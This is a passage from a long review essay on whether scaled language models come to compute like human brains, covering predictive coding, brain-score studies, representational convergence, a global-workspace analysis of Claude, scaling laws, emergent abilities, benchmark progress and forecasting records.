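The convergence claim is that scaled-up predictors come to compute as people do. Testing it requires understanding how both models and brains compute. Knowing how Claude adds or rhymes helps with the models, but neuroscientists understand the brain's computations far less completely. One influential theory, that brains also learn by predicting, does suggest a resemblance.

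### Brains as predictors

According to predictive coding, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and uses the errors to correct itself. In 1999 Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard published a model of the visual cortex that works this way. Each layer sends the layer below a prediction of that layer's activity, and the lower layer sends back the difference between the prediction and its actual activity. If the prediction is 10 and the activity is 12, the lower layer sends up an error of 2. The higher layer revises its prediction until the error is small. Over a longer time, the errors also change the connection strengths.

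Rao and Ballard trained their model on patches of natural photographs. Some of its error units then responded strongly to a short line and weakly to a longer one, as certain cells in the visual cortex do. The model suggests that these cells respond weakly to longer lines because long edges are common in nature, so the higher layer predicts them well and little error remains.

There is good evidence that brains make predictions. In 1980 Marta Kutas and Steven Hillyard found that when people read that someone had spread warm bread with socks, their brains produced a distinctive electrical response about 400 milliseconds after the word "socks". In 2012 Georg Keller and colleagues let mice run through a virtual corridor and briefly froze the picture while the mice kept running. Some cells in the visual cortex responded strongly to the mismatch between what the mice saw and what their running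 should have made them see.

The evidence for the full theory is weaker. For example, brains respond less to a picture they have just seen. This could mean that they predicted it, but tired cells would also respond less. Neuroscientists still dispute whether separate groups of cells carry predictions and errors throughout the cortex, as the theory requires. The evidence that brains predict is also much stronger than the evidence that they learn mainly by predicting.

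Predictive coding and next-token prediction both reduce prediction errors on unlabelled data, but they differ in what they predict and how they use the errors. In Rao and Ballard's model, every layer predicts the layer below, and errors flow between layers during perception. A language model predicts only the next token, and it computes the prediction error only in training, not when it answers a question. The standard training algorithm sends precise error signals back through every layer, and many neuroscientists doubt that brains do this in the same form.

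Experiments on people listening to speech show a closer resemblance. In 2022 Ariel Goldstein and colleagues reported recordings from electrodes on the brains of nine epilepsy patients who listened to a 30-minute podcast. The patients' brain activity contained information about the next word before the speaker began it, and their response after the word began depended on how surprising it was. In 2023 Charlotte Caucheteux and colleagues studied brain scans of 304 people listening to stories. A language model's activations predicted the brain activity better when the researchers added information about words further ahead, and the improvement was greatest at a distance of about eight words. People therefore seem to predict further ahead than a model's training task requires.

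### Predicting brain recordings from a model

Caucheteux and colleagues used what has become the standard way to compare a model with a brain. A person reads or listens to a text in a scanner, which measures blood oxygen in thousands of small cubes of brain tissue. Researchers run the same text through a language model and record its activations, a₁ to aₙ. For each cube, they then fit a weighted sum:

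predicted brain activity = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

Researchers fit the weights on one part of the recording and test them on the rest. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity. Because recordings are noisy, researchers often divide the correlation by an estimate of the highest correlation any model could reach. A correlation of 0.3 becomes 0.75 if the estimated maximum is 0.4.

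In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared how well 43 language models predicted human brain activity. The best model predicted nearly all of the predictable activity in one set of scans. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to predict brain activity better, but models that were better at other language tasks did not. The researchers concluded that prediction also shapes the brain's language system.

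Richard Antonello and Alexander Huth proposed instead that the models match brain recordings because they have learned a wide range of useful facts about language, and that a system could learn these without having the same goal as the brain. They found that, within a model, the representations that best predict the next word predict brain activity less well than others do.

Some of the high scores also came from a flaw in the method. In 2024 Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues re-examined three datasets that Schrimpf's team had used. Brain recordings change slowly, so two neighbouring moments look alike whatever the person is reading. If researchers randomly assign moments to training and testing, a method can score well by copying from the nearest training moment. With this kind of split, a feature that recorded only closeness in time beat the language models. When Feghhi and colleagues instead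 tested on unbroken stretches, sentence length, sentence position and the meanings of individual words together explained most of what the models had predicted in one dataset.

The match is partly real, however. In 2024, Greta Tuckute and colleagues used a GPT model to pick new sentences that it predicted would activate the brain's language areas strongly or hardly at all. The sentences had these effects in people whose scans were not used to fit the model. The model had captured something that affects those areas' responses. But it predicted only how strongly they would respond, and many different procedures could produce responses of the same strength.

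### Whether the match grows with scale

If scaling makes models more brain-like, larger models should predict brain recordings better. Antonello, Huth and Aditya Vaidya found in 2023 that they do, in models from 125 million to 30 billion parameters. The correlation between predicted and actual recordings rose by only about 15 per cent, although the largest model was 240 times the size of the smallest.

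Part of such a gain may be a side effect of the method, because a larger model has more activations and so gives the weighted sum more numbers to work with. When Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues controlled for this in 2025, a model's size no longer reliably predicted its brain score. They also found that scores rose during training mainly as the models learned grammar, and were less closely tied to the knowledge and reasoning that the models went on acquiring. Eghbal Hosseini and colleagues had earlier found that a GPT-2 model trained on 100 million words, about as many as a child encounters, predicted brain activity nearly as well as one trained on far more.

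On another measure, larger models match people less closely. People take longer to read surprising words, so researchers can test how well a model's probabilities predict reading times. Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler reported in 2023 that larger models predicted reading times less well than smaller ones. The larger models were too good at guessing words that slow people down, such as rare names. This is what one would expect from Yudkowsky's argument that predicting text is a different task from being human.

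Findings from vision are mixed too. In 2024, Abdulkadir Gokce and Schrimpf compared more than 600 image models and found that the match with people's behaviour kept improving with scale, while the match with brain activity levelled off.

Even a perfect match to the brain's language areas would leave out much of human intelligence. Some people with severe damage to those areas can no longer understand sentences but can still do arithmetic, play chess and solve logical problems. A model could therefore resemble the parts of the brain that process sentences but still reason very differently from a person.

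### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Other research compares models with one another. In 2024 Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola argued that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on the same representation of reality. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's story of prisoners who see only shadows on the wall of a cave. On this view, pictures and text are like different shadows of the same objects, and a good enough learner would work out what those objects are.

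Their test used photographs with captions. A vision model turns each photograph into a list of numbers, and a language model does the same with its caption. For each pair, the researchers find the ten other photographs that the vision model places closest to the photograph and the ten other captions that the language model places closest to the caption. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two sets have in common. If both models place a heron near an egret and a stork, they share those two neighbours, even though one model was trained only on images and the other only on text.

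Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with vision models. The best agreement was about 0.16, meaning that the lists shared fewer than two neighbours in ten on average. Unrelated lists would score about 0.01 (10/1,023) with 1,024 photographs. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 should count as strong agreement.

They also gave a mathematical reason to expect convergence. A certain kind of idealised learner looks at which observations occur together, and represents two observations a and b as similar to the degree

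log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b)) ]

The value is positive if a and b occur together more often than they would by chance. If pictures and sentences were complete records of the same events, these probabilities would be the same in both, so both learners would learn the same similarities. But captions leave out most of what a photograph shows, and photographs leave out much of what people write about, so the argument applies only to what both record.

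### Correcting for the size of the models

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger models can get higher similarity scores without being more alike. One reason is width, the number of values a model uses to represent each input. Some common measures compare the arrangement of all the inputs at once. When models use thousands of values to represent about a thousand inputs, these measures show some similarity even between sets of random numbers, and the scores rise with width.

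The other reason is the number of layers. Nobody knows in advance which layers of two models should match, so researchers compare every pair and report the highest score. Comparing a 32-layer model with a 24-layer model gives 768 pairs, and the highest of 768 chance scores will usually be higher than the highest of 50.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the data, so that each photograph was paired with the wrong caption. Any similarity that remains must be due to chance. They repeated the whole analysis on many shuffled versions, including the search for the best pair of layers, and found the score τ that chance exceeds only 5 per cent of the time. If the real score is s and a perfect score is 1, the corrected score is

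(s − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ

A raw score of 0.30 becomes 0.07 if chance often produces 0.25, but 0.29 if chance rarely produces more than 0.01.

They applied this correction to 204 pairs of language and vision models. It reduced the correlation between one common measure of overall similarity and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and the similarity no longer rose systematically with model size. The correlation between shared neighbours and capability stayed near 0.85. In a further test, the models matched on which items were neighbours but not on how far apart they were. The pattern was similar for video, in a test that followed a 2026 study by Zhu and colleagues, although the match improved with the language model's capability only if the video model was large enough.

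Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on which inputs they represent as close to each other. Similarly, two maps of a country could show the same towns as closest to each other but differ in every distance and in the shape of the coast. The result concerns language models from 2022 and 2023 and may not apply to newer ones, but it is good evidence that some of the convergence reported earlier came from the way researchers measured it.

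The remaining agreement is interesting because a model trained only on text has no obvious reason to place herons near the same things as a vision model does. But people took the photographs and wrote the captions, so the agreement may partly reflect what people notice and mention. Agreement about which things are neighbours also doesn't show how a model uses that information. A librarian who has read two books and a search engine that has counted their words might both group them together.

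### A workspace inside Claude

Researchers at Anthropic have compared language models with a theory of how the brain organises thought. In 1988 the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed that the brain consists of many specialised processors that work in parallel, mostly without our awareness. A small amount of selected information enters a shared "global workspace" that all the processors can read. Dehaene and Naccache, in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, describe the version that they and Jean-Pierre Changeux developed, in which cells with long connections broadcast this information across the brain. On their account, being conscious of something just means that it has entered the workspace. Many philosophers disagree, but researchers can test the theory as an account of flexible thinking whether or not it also explains experience.

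In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study mainly of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They looked for representations that the model is in a position to put into words. Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to the activations in a middle layer would change the final layer, both at the current token and at later ones. For each layer, they average this effect over 1,000 prompts:

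J = average of (change in the final layer ÷ change in the middle layer)

Both layers are long lists of numbers, so J is a table with an entry for every pair of numbers, one from each layer. Combining J with the model's last step, which turns the final layer into scores for tokens, gives a direction in the middle layer for each token in the vocabulary. Activity along the "spider" direction makes the model more likely, on average, to output "spider" at some point. Because of the averaging, these directions reflect what the model could output in many situations, not only what it is about to output in one.

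The researchers call combinations of a few such directions the J-space. When Claude reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the "spider" direction becomes active, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced it with the "ant" direction, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions that need an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70 per cent of the time.

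One experiment used passages in Spanish. The researchers swapped the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one and gave Claude different tasks. When asked which language the passage was in, Claude said French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, and when asked for the country's currency before the euro, it said the franc instead of the peseta. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, and it could still detect when a French sentence interrupted the Spanish. The results were much the same across eight passages.

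Claude therefore seems to use one representation of the language to talk and reason about it, and something else to write in it. The theory predicts this division between flexible and automatic processing. Claude's line-breaking skill, which Anthropic had traced earlier, shows the same division. While Claude is only breaking lines, no character count appears in the J-space, and changing the counts there doesn't affect where the line ends. When someone asks for the count, it appears there, and changing it changes the answer.

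The researchers then removed the ten most active J-space directions at every token, over a range of layers, but kept the directions for words the model was about to say. Claude could still judge whether a review was positive, find an answer in a passage and answer multiple-choice questions. Its accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate step fell almost to zero when they removed the directions from the widest range of layers. Claude also became worse than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 at tasks such as translating, summarising and writing sonnets. Its performance on school mathematics problems declined less when it could write out its reasoning, presumably because it then had less to keep in the J-space.

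This result fits the theory less well than the Spanish experiment does. Translation is fairly automatic for a fluent bilingual person, yet performance on it fell sharply, while performance on academic multiple-choice questions did not. The researchers acknowledge that it isn't always clear in advance which tasks will need the J-space, and suggest that a language model's "automatic" tasks could be defined as those that don't need it. That would make the finding that automatic tasks do not need the J-space true by definition. A stronger test would have people classify tasks as automatic or not before the experiment.

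The J-space is small but has a large influence. About 25 of its directions are active at a time, and together they account for less than 10 per cent of the variation in the model's activations. The researchers used another method to build representations of unstated intermediate steps, then divided each into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. Swapping the inside part changed the answer as intended in 61 per cent of cases. Swapping the outside part, which was much larger, did so in only 28 per cent of cases, and in 6 per cent when the researchers kept it from affecting the J-space.

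Broadcasting is less reliable. If a single representation of France serves many purposes, replacing it with that of China should change the answers about the country's capital, language and continent. It did, but across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 swaps worked, or 101 at double strength. Swaps worked most often for countries and least often for numbers. Claude may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the method may target the wrong place for them.

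### What matches the theory of the brain

Dehaene and Naccache see several parallels between the model's workspace and the human one. In both, they say, the contents are available for speech, a small selection of information influences many processes, and flexible reasoning depends on the workspace more than routine processing does. They note that the model's design doesn't separate a workspace from the rest of the model, and suggest that brains and machines may both develop this arrangement because it solves a common problem.

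The model's ability to put these representations into words is weak evidence for a parallel with human brains, because the Jacobian lens selects representations by their effect on what the model says. Their effects on reasoning are much better evidence, because the method could have found representations that affected only word choice.

The commentary also lists differences. The brain's workspace depends on recurrence, signals travelling round loops of cells to keep a thought active. When a transformer computes a token, information moves only forward through the layers. Dehaene and Naccache think that successive layers may partly play the role of successive moments in the brain, and that the model forms a kind of loop when it reads the tokens it has just written. But the model is inactive when nobody is running it, whereas a brain is active even at rest.

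The theory also predicts dedicated neurons with long connections, especially towards the front of the brain. The J-space consists of directions across the same units that carry everything else, so it has no units of its own. Dehaene and Naccache think this difference matters for how brains build a workspace, but not for whether machines can have one.

Ignition is harder to judge. When a faint picture becomes just strong enough for a person to notice, brain activity jumps suddenly and spreads, about a quarter of a second after the picture appears. Dehaene and Naccache asked for a similar test, and the final paper includes one, in which the researchers blended the input for two countries in different proportions. In the early layers, the activations followed the proportions smoothly. From a little over a third of the way through the network, they switched abruptly from one country to the other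 as the blend changed. Dehaene and Naccache still think that ignition "remains to be fully demonstrated". A network without a workspace might also switch abruptly if it has to select one country before it can retrieve facts about it.

Estimates of capacity differ too. Twenty-five directions is far more than the three or four items people can usually hold in mind, but many of the directions concern the same idea. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present at any point, and one or two in any single layer. When the words were all animals, nearly all of them appeared, including some Claude had not yet read. Claude seems to have represented the category rather than remembered each word.

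All these comparisons are with a theory that may be wrong about people, so a model could match the theory closely and still not match the brain. A group of laboratories tested the theory against a rival in 256 people and published the results in 2025. The theory predicts a second burst of activity at the front of the brain when a picture disappears, but the researchers mostly failed to find one.

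Dehaene and Naccache, like a group led by Patrick Butlin of Eleos AI Research, report that the workspace described in the study was already present in the base model, the version that exists after pretraining and before the later stages. Later training seems to have changed the workspace's contents to reflect the assistant's point of view. If they are right, next-token prediction was enough to produce the workspace, whatever reinforcement learning added afterwards.

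### Who has checked the workspace

Anthropic developed Claude, invented the method and ran the experiments. It also chose the experts whose responses it published in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Dehaene and Naccache have a stake in the theory that the results appear to support. None of this makes the results wrong, but outsiders cannot repeat the experiments on Claude itself, because Anthropic does not release the model's parameters.

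Researchers can use the Jacobian lens on open models. Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies how language models work internally, reports replicating the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model from another developer. He is convinced that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results and that the lens gives access to it. He is less sure about the finer details of its structure and takes no strong position on whether it resembles the brain's workspace.

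Nanda also gives a reason to expect such a memory. A model that has to work out (3 + 4) × 2 in one pass must store the 7 somewhere. If many parts of the model might use a concept, storing it in the same form for all of them is efficient, just as programmers use a standard format for data shared between programs. Nanda bases this explanation on what a transformer needs and does not mention brains.

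Butlin and colleagues distinguish three claims that people can conflate when they use the word "workspace". They find strong evidence that some representations are especially available for report and reasoning. They are less sure that these representations form a single connected stream, in which the current contents influence what enters next. The full theory also requires specialised modules that compete for entry to the workspace and receive what it broadcasts, and the paper does not establish that Claude has such modules.

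### One function, many mechanisms

Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij argue in *Modern Alchemy* that even if a future model's activations predicted brain recordings perfectly, we could not conclude that the model computes as a brain does. Their argument rests on multiple realisability, the principle that many different mechanisms can carry out the same function.

They compare two historical attempts to copy something. Europeans spent centuries trying to reproduce Chinese porcelain, and made true porcelain only in 1708. The more closely a sample matched the original in whiteness, hardness and translucency, the more reason they had to think they had made the same substance.

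In the late 1960s the Soviet Union and its allies set out to copy IBM's System/360 computers, so that they could run IBM's programs and get the same outputs. By 1971 they had a working copy. The circuits inside could be quite different from IBM's, and according to a CIA report, one of the copies handled its instructions in a way that did not seem to come from any Western machine. Comparing electrical activity in an IBM computer and its copy would therefore have been a poor way to find out whether the copy worked. Even two identical laptops can show completely different activity if they are running different programs.

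Guest and colleagues accuse some neuroscientists of mixing up the two cases. These researchers say the mind is a computer, but treat a match between a model and brain data like a match between two samples of porcelain. If the mind is a computer, countless mechanisms could produce the same behaviour, and similar activity does not show which one the brain uses.

The objection works well against brain scores. Suppose a model that computes like a brain has a 95 per cent chance of a high score, and one that has only learned useful features of language has an 80 per cent chance. The likelihood ratio is then only about 1.2, so a high score would raise a 50 per cent probability that the model computes like a brain to about 54 per cent. Agreement about nearest neighbours has the same weakness. So does humanlike behaviour, since even small networks trained on the same sums can learn different ways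 of doing them.

However, Guest and colleagues go too far when they claim that correlations are irrelevant if the mind is a computer. Even if countless mechanisms are possible, they need not be equally likely, and learning may favour a few that are simple or efficient. In their own example, the Soviet copies also matched IBM's machines at one internal level. Both used the same set of basic instructions, although different circuits carried them out. The claim that language models come to work like brains is about something like this middle level, which Marr called algorithmic, so it does not require a model to have neurons.

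For the same reason, multiple realisability weakens some arguments against convergence. The lack of dedicated neurons in the J-space does not prove that Claude organises information differently from a person, just as different circuits did not prove that the Soviet machines used different instructions. The lack of recurrence may be a stronger objection, because it could limit which procedures the model can carry out without writing anything down.

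Mistakes and timing can help distinguish procedures even when the final answers agree. Someone who adds by counting on their fingers takes longer as the numbers get larger, while someone who remembers the answer does not. Psychologists have long used such patterns to infer how people think. Such evidence could support the convergence claim, but the study of reading times suggests that larger models are becoming less like people in this respect.

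Much of the objection does not apply to the swapping experiments, because they do not depend on a resemblance between two sets of activity. When replacing Claude's representation of "Spanish" with "French" changes the author it names but not the language it writes in, we learn that naming the author depends on that representation and choosing the language does not. This is evidence about how Claude works, whether or not brains work the same way. Dehaene and Naccache call the experiment a dream for neuroscientists, who can study brain injuries or stimulate a patch of cortex but cannot yet exchange one thought for another in a person.

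## What the record of scaling and capabilities shows

The sufficiency claim is a forecast about models that nobody has trained yet, so the closest thing to a test is what happened each time developers trained a larger model.

### What more computing power buys

Under the weak scaling hypothesis, loss (L) follows L = a·Cᵏ, where C is computing power, so halving the loss takes 2^(1/|k|) times as much computing power. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin cite exponents between −0.07 and −0.35 for models of images, sound and language. Halving the loss takes about 7 times as much computing power at −0.35 and about 20,000 times as much at −0.07. For GPT-3's exponent of −0.048, the figure is about 1.9 million. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) report in *From AGI to ASI* that the computing power behind the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year for a decade. At that rate, a 1.9-million-fold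 increase would take a little over ten years.

A power law of this form cannot hold forever. It implies that enough computing power would bring the loss as close to zero as anyone likes, and the entropy of text prevents that. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula with a floor:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and 1.69 is the estimated entropy of the text, which is the lowest loss any model could reach (one unit here is 1.44 bits). Their model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, which gives a loss of about 1.94. A model ten times larger, trained on ten times more text, would need about 100 times more computing power and have a loss of about 1.81. The total loss would be only 6 per cent lower, but the part above the entropy would halve, from 0.25 to 0.12.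 How much further the loss can fall depends on the entropy, which Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues re-estimated at 1.82 in 2024.

The formula has no term for arithmetic, planning or any other ability. A drop of 0.12 in loss could come from slightly better guesses on every token, or from a new skill that lowers the loss by 2 on 6 per cent of tokens and leaves the others unchanged. Researchers have to test the model to find out which happened.

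### Whether the scaling hypotheses could be proved wrong

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin consider the weak hypothesis falsifiable because the loss might stop falling as computing power grows. They find it uninteresting on its own because people care about the loss mainly in the hope that lowering it will bring new abilities.

Defenders of the strong hypothesis usually say that these abilities appear suddenly and unpredictably. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin object that this leaves nothing to test, because a defender can say that the next model will have any ability the current one lacks, and can count any unexpected ability as a success. They ask defenders to publicly register which abilities they expect before a model is trained.

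They also doubt that existing tests measure the right thing. People who do well on one reasoning test tend to do well on others, which suggests that the tests measure a common ability. Models' scores may not be correlated in this way, so a model with an IQ score of 150 may lack the ability that the score indicates in a person.

Their objection is correct for the hypothesis as they define it, but a proponent can drop the claim that abilities are unpredictable and still hold that they improve as the loss falls. The weak hypothesis is harder to refute than they suggest. Genewein and colleagues say that scaling laws have been highly predictive over a limited range, and cite cases in which simple scaling laws failed. But when a curve bends, a defender can fit a new one or blame the data. To rule this out, someone would have to state the exponent and the range in advance.

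### Sudden abilities and the choice of metric

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues listed many abilities they called emergent, meaning that smaller models lacked them and larger models had them. On some tests, such as adding three-digit numbers, scores stayed close to zero as models grew, then jumped at a certain size.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in 2023 that the suddenness often comes from the scoring. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns credit only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰. As p rises from 50 to 80, 90 and 99 per cent, the score rises from 0.1 to 11, 35 and 90 per cent. The model improves steadily, but its score stays near zero for a long stretch and then climbs steeply. When the researchers gave partial credit for arithmetic,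 the GPT models' jumps mostly disappeared. They also made image networks seem to gain abilities suddenly by scoring them more harshly.

The jump is still real for a person who needs a correct sum, because a total with one wrong digit is useless. Some thresholds also remain when the metric changes. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues trained models of different sizes on the same data and found that models with the same loss did about equally well on many tests, whatever their size. On some tests, including school mathematics, the models did no better than guessing until the loss fell below about 2.2, and smoother metrics did not remove the threshold. A model's loss therefore indicates something about its abilities, but the researchers found the threshold by testing models on both sides of it.

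Schaeffer and colleagues' criticism helps proponents of scaling in one way. If abilities grow smoothly even when a strict metric makes the growth look sudden, researchers may be able to forecast them, which would make the strong hypothesis testable.

Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI registered such a forecast of how well it would solve a set of programming problems, extrapolating from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. The prediction was close, although GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems. In 2024 Charlie Snell and colleagues tried to forecast abilities that small models did not yet show. They fine-tuned small models on a task, which made the ability appear at a smaller scale, and used the size of this shift to estimate the scale at which it would appear without fine-tuning. In some cases this worked for models trained with up to four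 times the computing power, which is about one year's growth at the recent rate.

Both are successes for the strong hypothesis, because the predictions could have been wrong. But the researchers needed an existing test of the ability and smaller models that showed some sign of it, at least after fine-tuning. Nobody has used these methods to forecast general intelligence, for which there is no agreed test.

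### Two benchmarks that models were supposed to find hard

ARC-AGI-2 is the 2025 version of Chollet's visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The designers chose puzzles that require combining several rules or noticing when a rule applies, and that a program cannot easily solve by trying huge numbers of candidate rules. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports a study in which untrained people could solve every puzzle, though no one person had to solve them all.

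OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 3.0 per cent on ARC Prize's test in May 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 37.6 per cent that December (ARC Prize, 2025), and by July 2026 the best verified score was 92.5 per cent. Models from more than one developer have passed 90 per cent. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reports a score above that level for GPT-5.6, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports 90.4 per cent for Claude Opus 5.

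FrontierMath Tier 4 is an advanced mathematics test from Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch asked professional mathematicians for 50 problems, each about as hard as a short research project and with a definite answer that a program can check. The best model solved about 5 per cent in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a version in which Epoch had removed or repaired faulty problems.

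AI's wider record in mathematics is similar. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* reports that five years ago an OpenAI system scored 55 per cent on a test of school arithmetic problems, while a group of children aged nine to twelve scored 60 per cent. By 2023, OpenAI's best model scored 700 out of 800 on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam. Genewein and colleagues now list batches of research manuscripts among the outputs of AI systems, many with proofs that a computer can check.

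These results are strong evidence against the view that systems built on language models can only repeat what they have read. They are weaker evidence of general intelligence, because developers can train on similar problems once a test is public. In the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 competition, 1,455 teams worked within a tight budget, and the winners, researchers at NVIDIA, scored 24 per cent at 20 cents per puzzle. NVIDIA says they did it by fine-tuning a model with 4 billion parameters, which beat far larger models. A high score can therefore come from practice on one kind of puzzle as well as from broad ability. FrontierMath leaves out the parts of research that have no short, checkable answer, such as choosing a worthwhile problem.

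Progress continued in the autumn of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Carbon led the Artificial Analysis index, which combines nine tests, with a score of 59. Claude Fable 5.2 later overtook it with 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. But the best model scored only 12 per cent on the test in *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), which was published in November and covers work such as chip design, law and materials science. That result shows a gap in ability today, though it is poor evidence that the gap will last, because designers of new tests look for tasks that current models fail, and both ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath Tier 4 also began with very low scores.

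### Predictions that went wrong

Some sceptics made specific predictions that turned out to be wrong. In a January 2022 interview, LeCun said that no text explains that an object on a table will move when you push the table, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. Chatbots were answering such questions correctly within about a year. In January 2023, just after ChatGPT failed to get a good grade on his midterm exam, the economist Bryan Caplan bet that no AI would reliably earn As on his exams before 2029. GPT-4 got an A on the same midterm a few months later. When Epoch launched the first FrontierMath problems in November 2024, the mathematician Terence Tao expected the hardest of them to remain beyond AI for at least several years. Less than two years later, models had solved nearly all of the even harder Tier 4 problems.

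The proponents' record is also poor. Scaling did follow a regular pattern, but people extrapolated the wrong version of it. In 2020, OpenAI's scaling laws implied that developers with more computing power should spend most of it on larger models and relatively little on more text. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues showed that model size and the amount of text should grow together. Their model, Chinchilla, beat a model four times its size trained with the same amount of computing power.

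In April 2024 Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than the smartest human within two years. That deadline has passed, and no system clearly fits the description. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said AI would be writing 90 per cent of code in three to six months and essentially all of it in twelve. That October he said the 90 per cent figure was true within Anthropic and some companies it worked with, a limit he had not stated before. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, forecast that coding agents would score 85 per cent on a popular programming test by mid-2025. The best published scores that August were about 75 per cent.

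Some sceptical predictions have held up. In December 2022 Gary Marcus predicted that GPT-4 would still confidently make things up, and it did. Four years later, Tom's Hardware reports a best score of 54 on a test that penalises wrong answers and is scored from −100 to 100.

Other claims cannot be tested at all. Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, repeated Chollet's earlier claim that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years by drawing the field into language models. To test this, we would need to know what researchers would otherwise have discovered. The claim is as hard to refute as the version of the strong scaling hypothesis that Rushing and Gomez-Lavin criticise.

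In these cases, sceptics were mostly wrong about what models would be able to do on tests, and proponents about how soon AI would take over real work. The cases are not a random sample, but the difference has a plausible explanation. A test provides all the necessary information and a clear standard of success, while much of the work in a job is finding out what the problem is. If so, the fact that models passed tests early is not enough reason to expect them to take over jobs on the same schedule.

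### What experts and forecasters expected

In a survey of 475 AI researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, published in March 2025, 76 per cent thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling current approaches would lead to AGI (Voss 2026, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*). This is the most direct evidence of what researchers think about the sufficiency claim, although "current approaches" could mean pretraining alone or everything that laboratories now do. The researchers also answered before most of the gains on ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath. In a more recent interview quoted by Transformer, Hassabis said there was about a 50 per cent chance that one or two big ideas are still missing.

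The dates researchers give in surveys depend heavily on the question. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND Corporation report, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) describe a large survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous survey. Their median date for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines, was 2116. Some of that 69-year gap reflects the time adoption takes, but Sarma and colleagues note that rewording the question while keeping the same definition can move estimates by 10 to 15 years.

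Forecasts of test scores are more useful for judging forecasters, because the dates for many of them have already passed. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best score on a set of competition mathematics problems in June 2022. Their central forecast was about 13 per cent, and the best score was 50 per cent. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, people with strong forecasting records gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6 per cent. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached that standard in July 2025.

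These misses are evidence that even careful forecasters expected too little, but they are not independent, because all of them concern mathematics, where a program can check answers and developers have concentrated their training. Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasts of AGI have no comparable record, since none has come true and few have passed their date. Excessive caution about the Olympiad therefore does not establish whether forecasts of general intelligence are also too cautious.

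### Drawing out an ability or adding one

The systems behind the recent scores combine pretraining with reinforcement learning and chains of thought, and often with tools such as a proof checker. The record is good evidence that learning at scale works, but its support for the claim that next-token prediction alone is enough depends on what these additions contribute.

A score of 92.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 does little to show whether pretraining supplies the ability and later stages only draw it out, or whether reinforcement learning and search add something that prediction did not provide. The score is about equally likely in either case.

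Comparisons between models seem at first to favour the second view. On the original version of ARC, GPT-3 scored 0 per cent in 2020 and the much larger GPT-4o scored 5 per cent in 2024. In December 2024 an early version of o3 scored about 76 per cent. Its developers had trained it with reinforcement learning to reason at length, and had also trained it on some of the public practice puzzles. In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which relied mainly on more pretraining. On a difficult school mathematics competition, GPT-4o scored 9 per cent, GPT-4.5 scored 37 per cent, and o3-mini, a small reasoning model, scored 87 per cent.

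More pretraining clearly helped, but reinforcement learning helped more and probably cost less. These gains do not show whether reinforcement learning created the ability or taught the model to work step by step with what it had already learned in pretraining. In 2022, before developers trained language models to reason, researchers at Google gave the pretrained model PaLM a few worked examples in its prompt, which led it to write out its steps. Its score on school arithmetic problems rose from 18 to 57 per cent without any further training.

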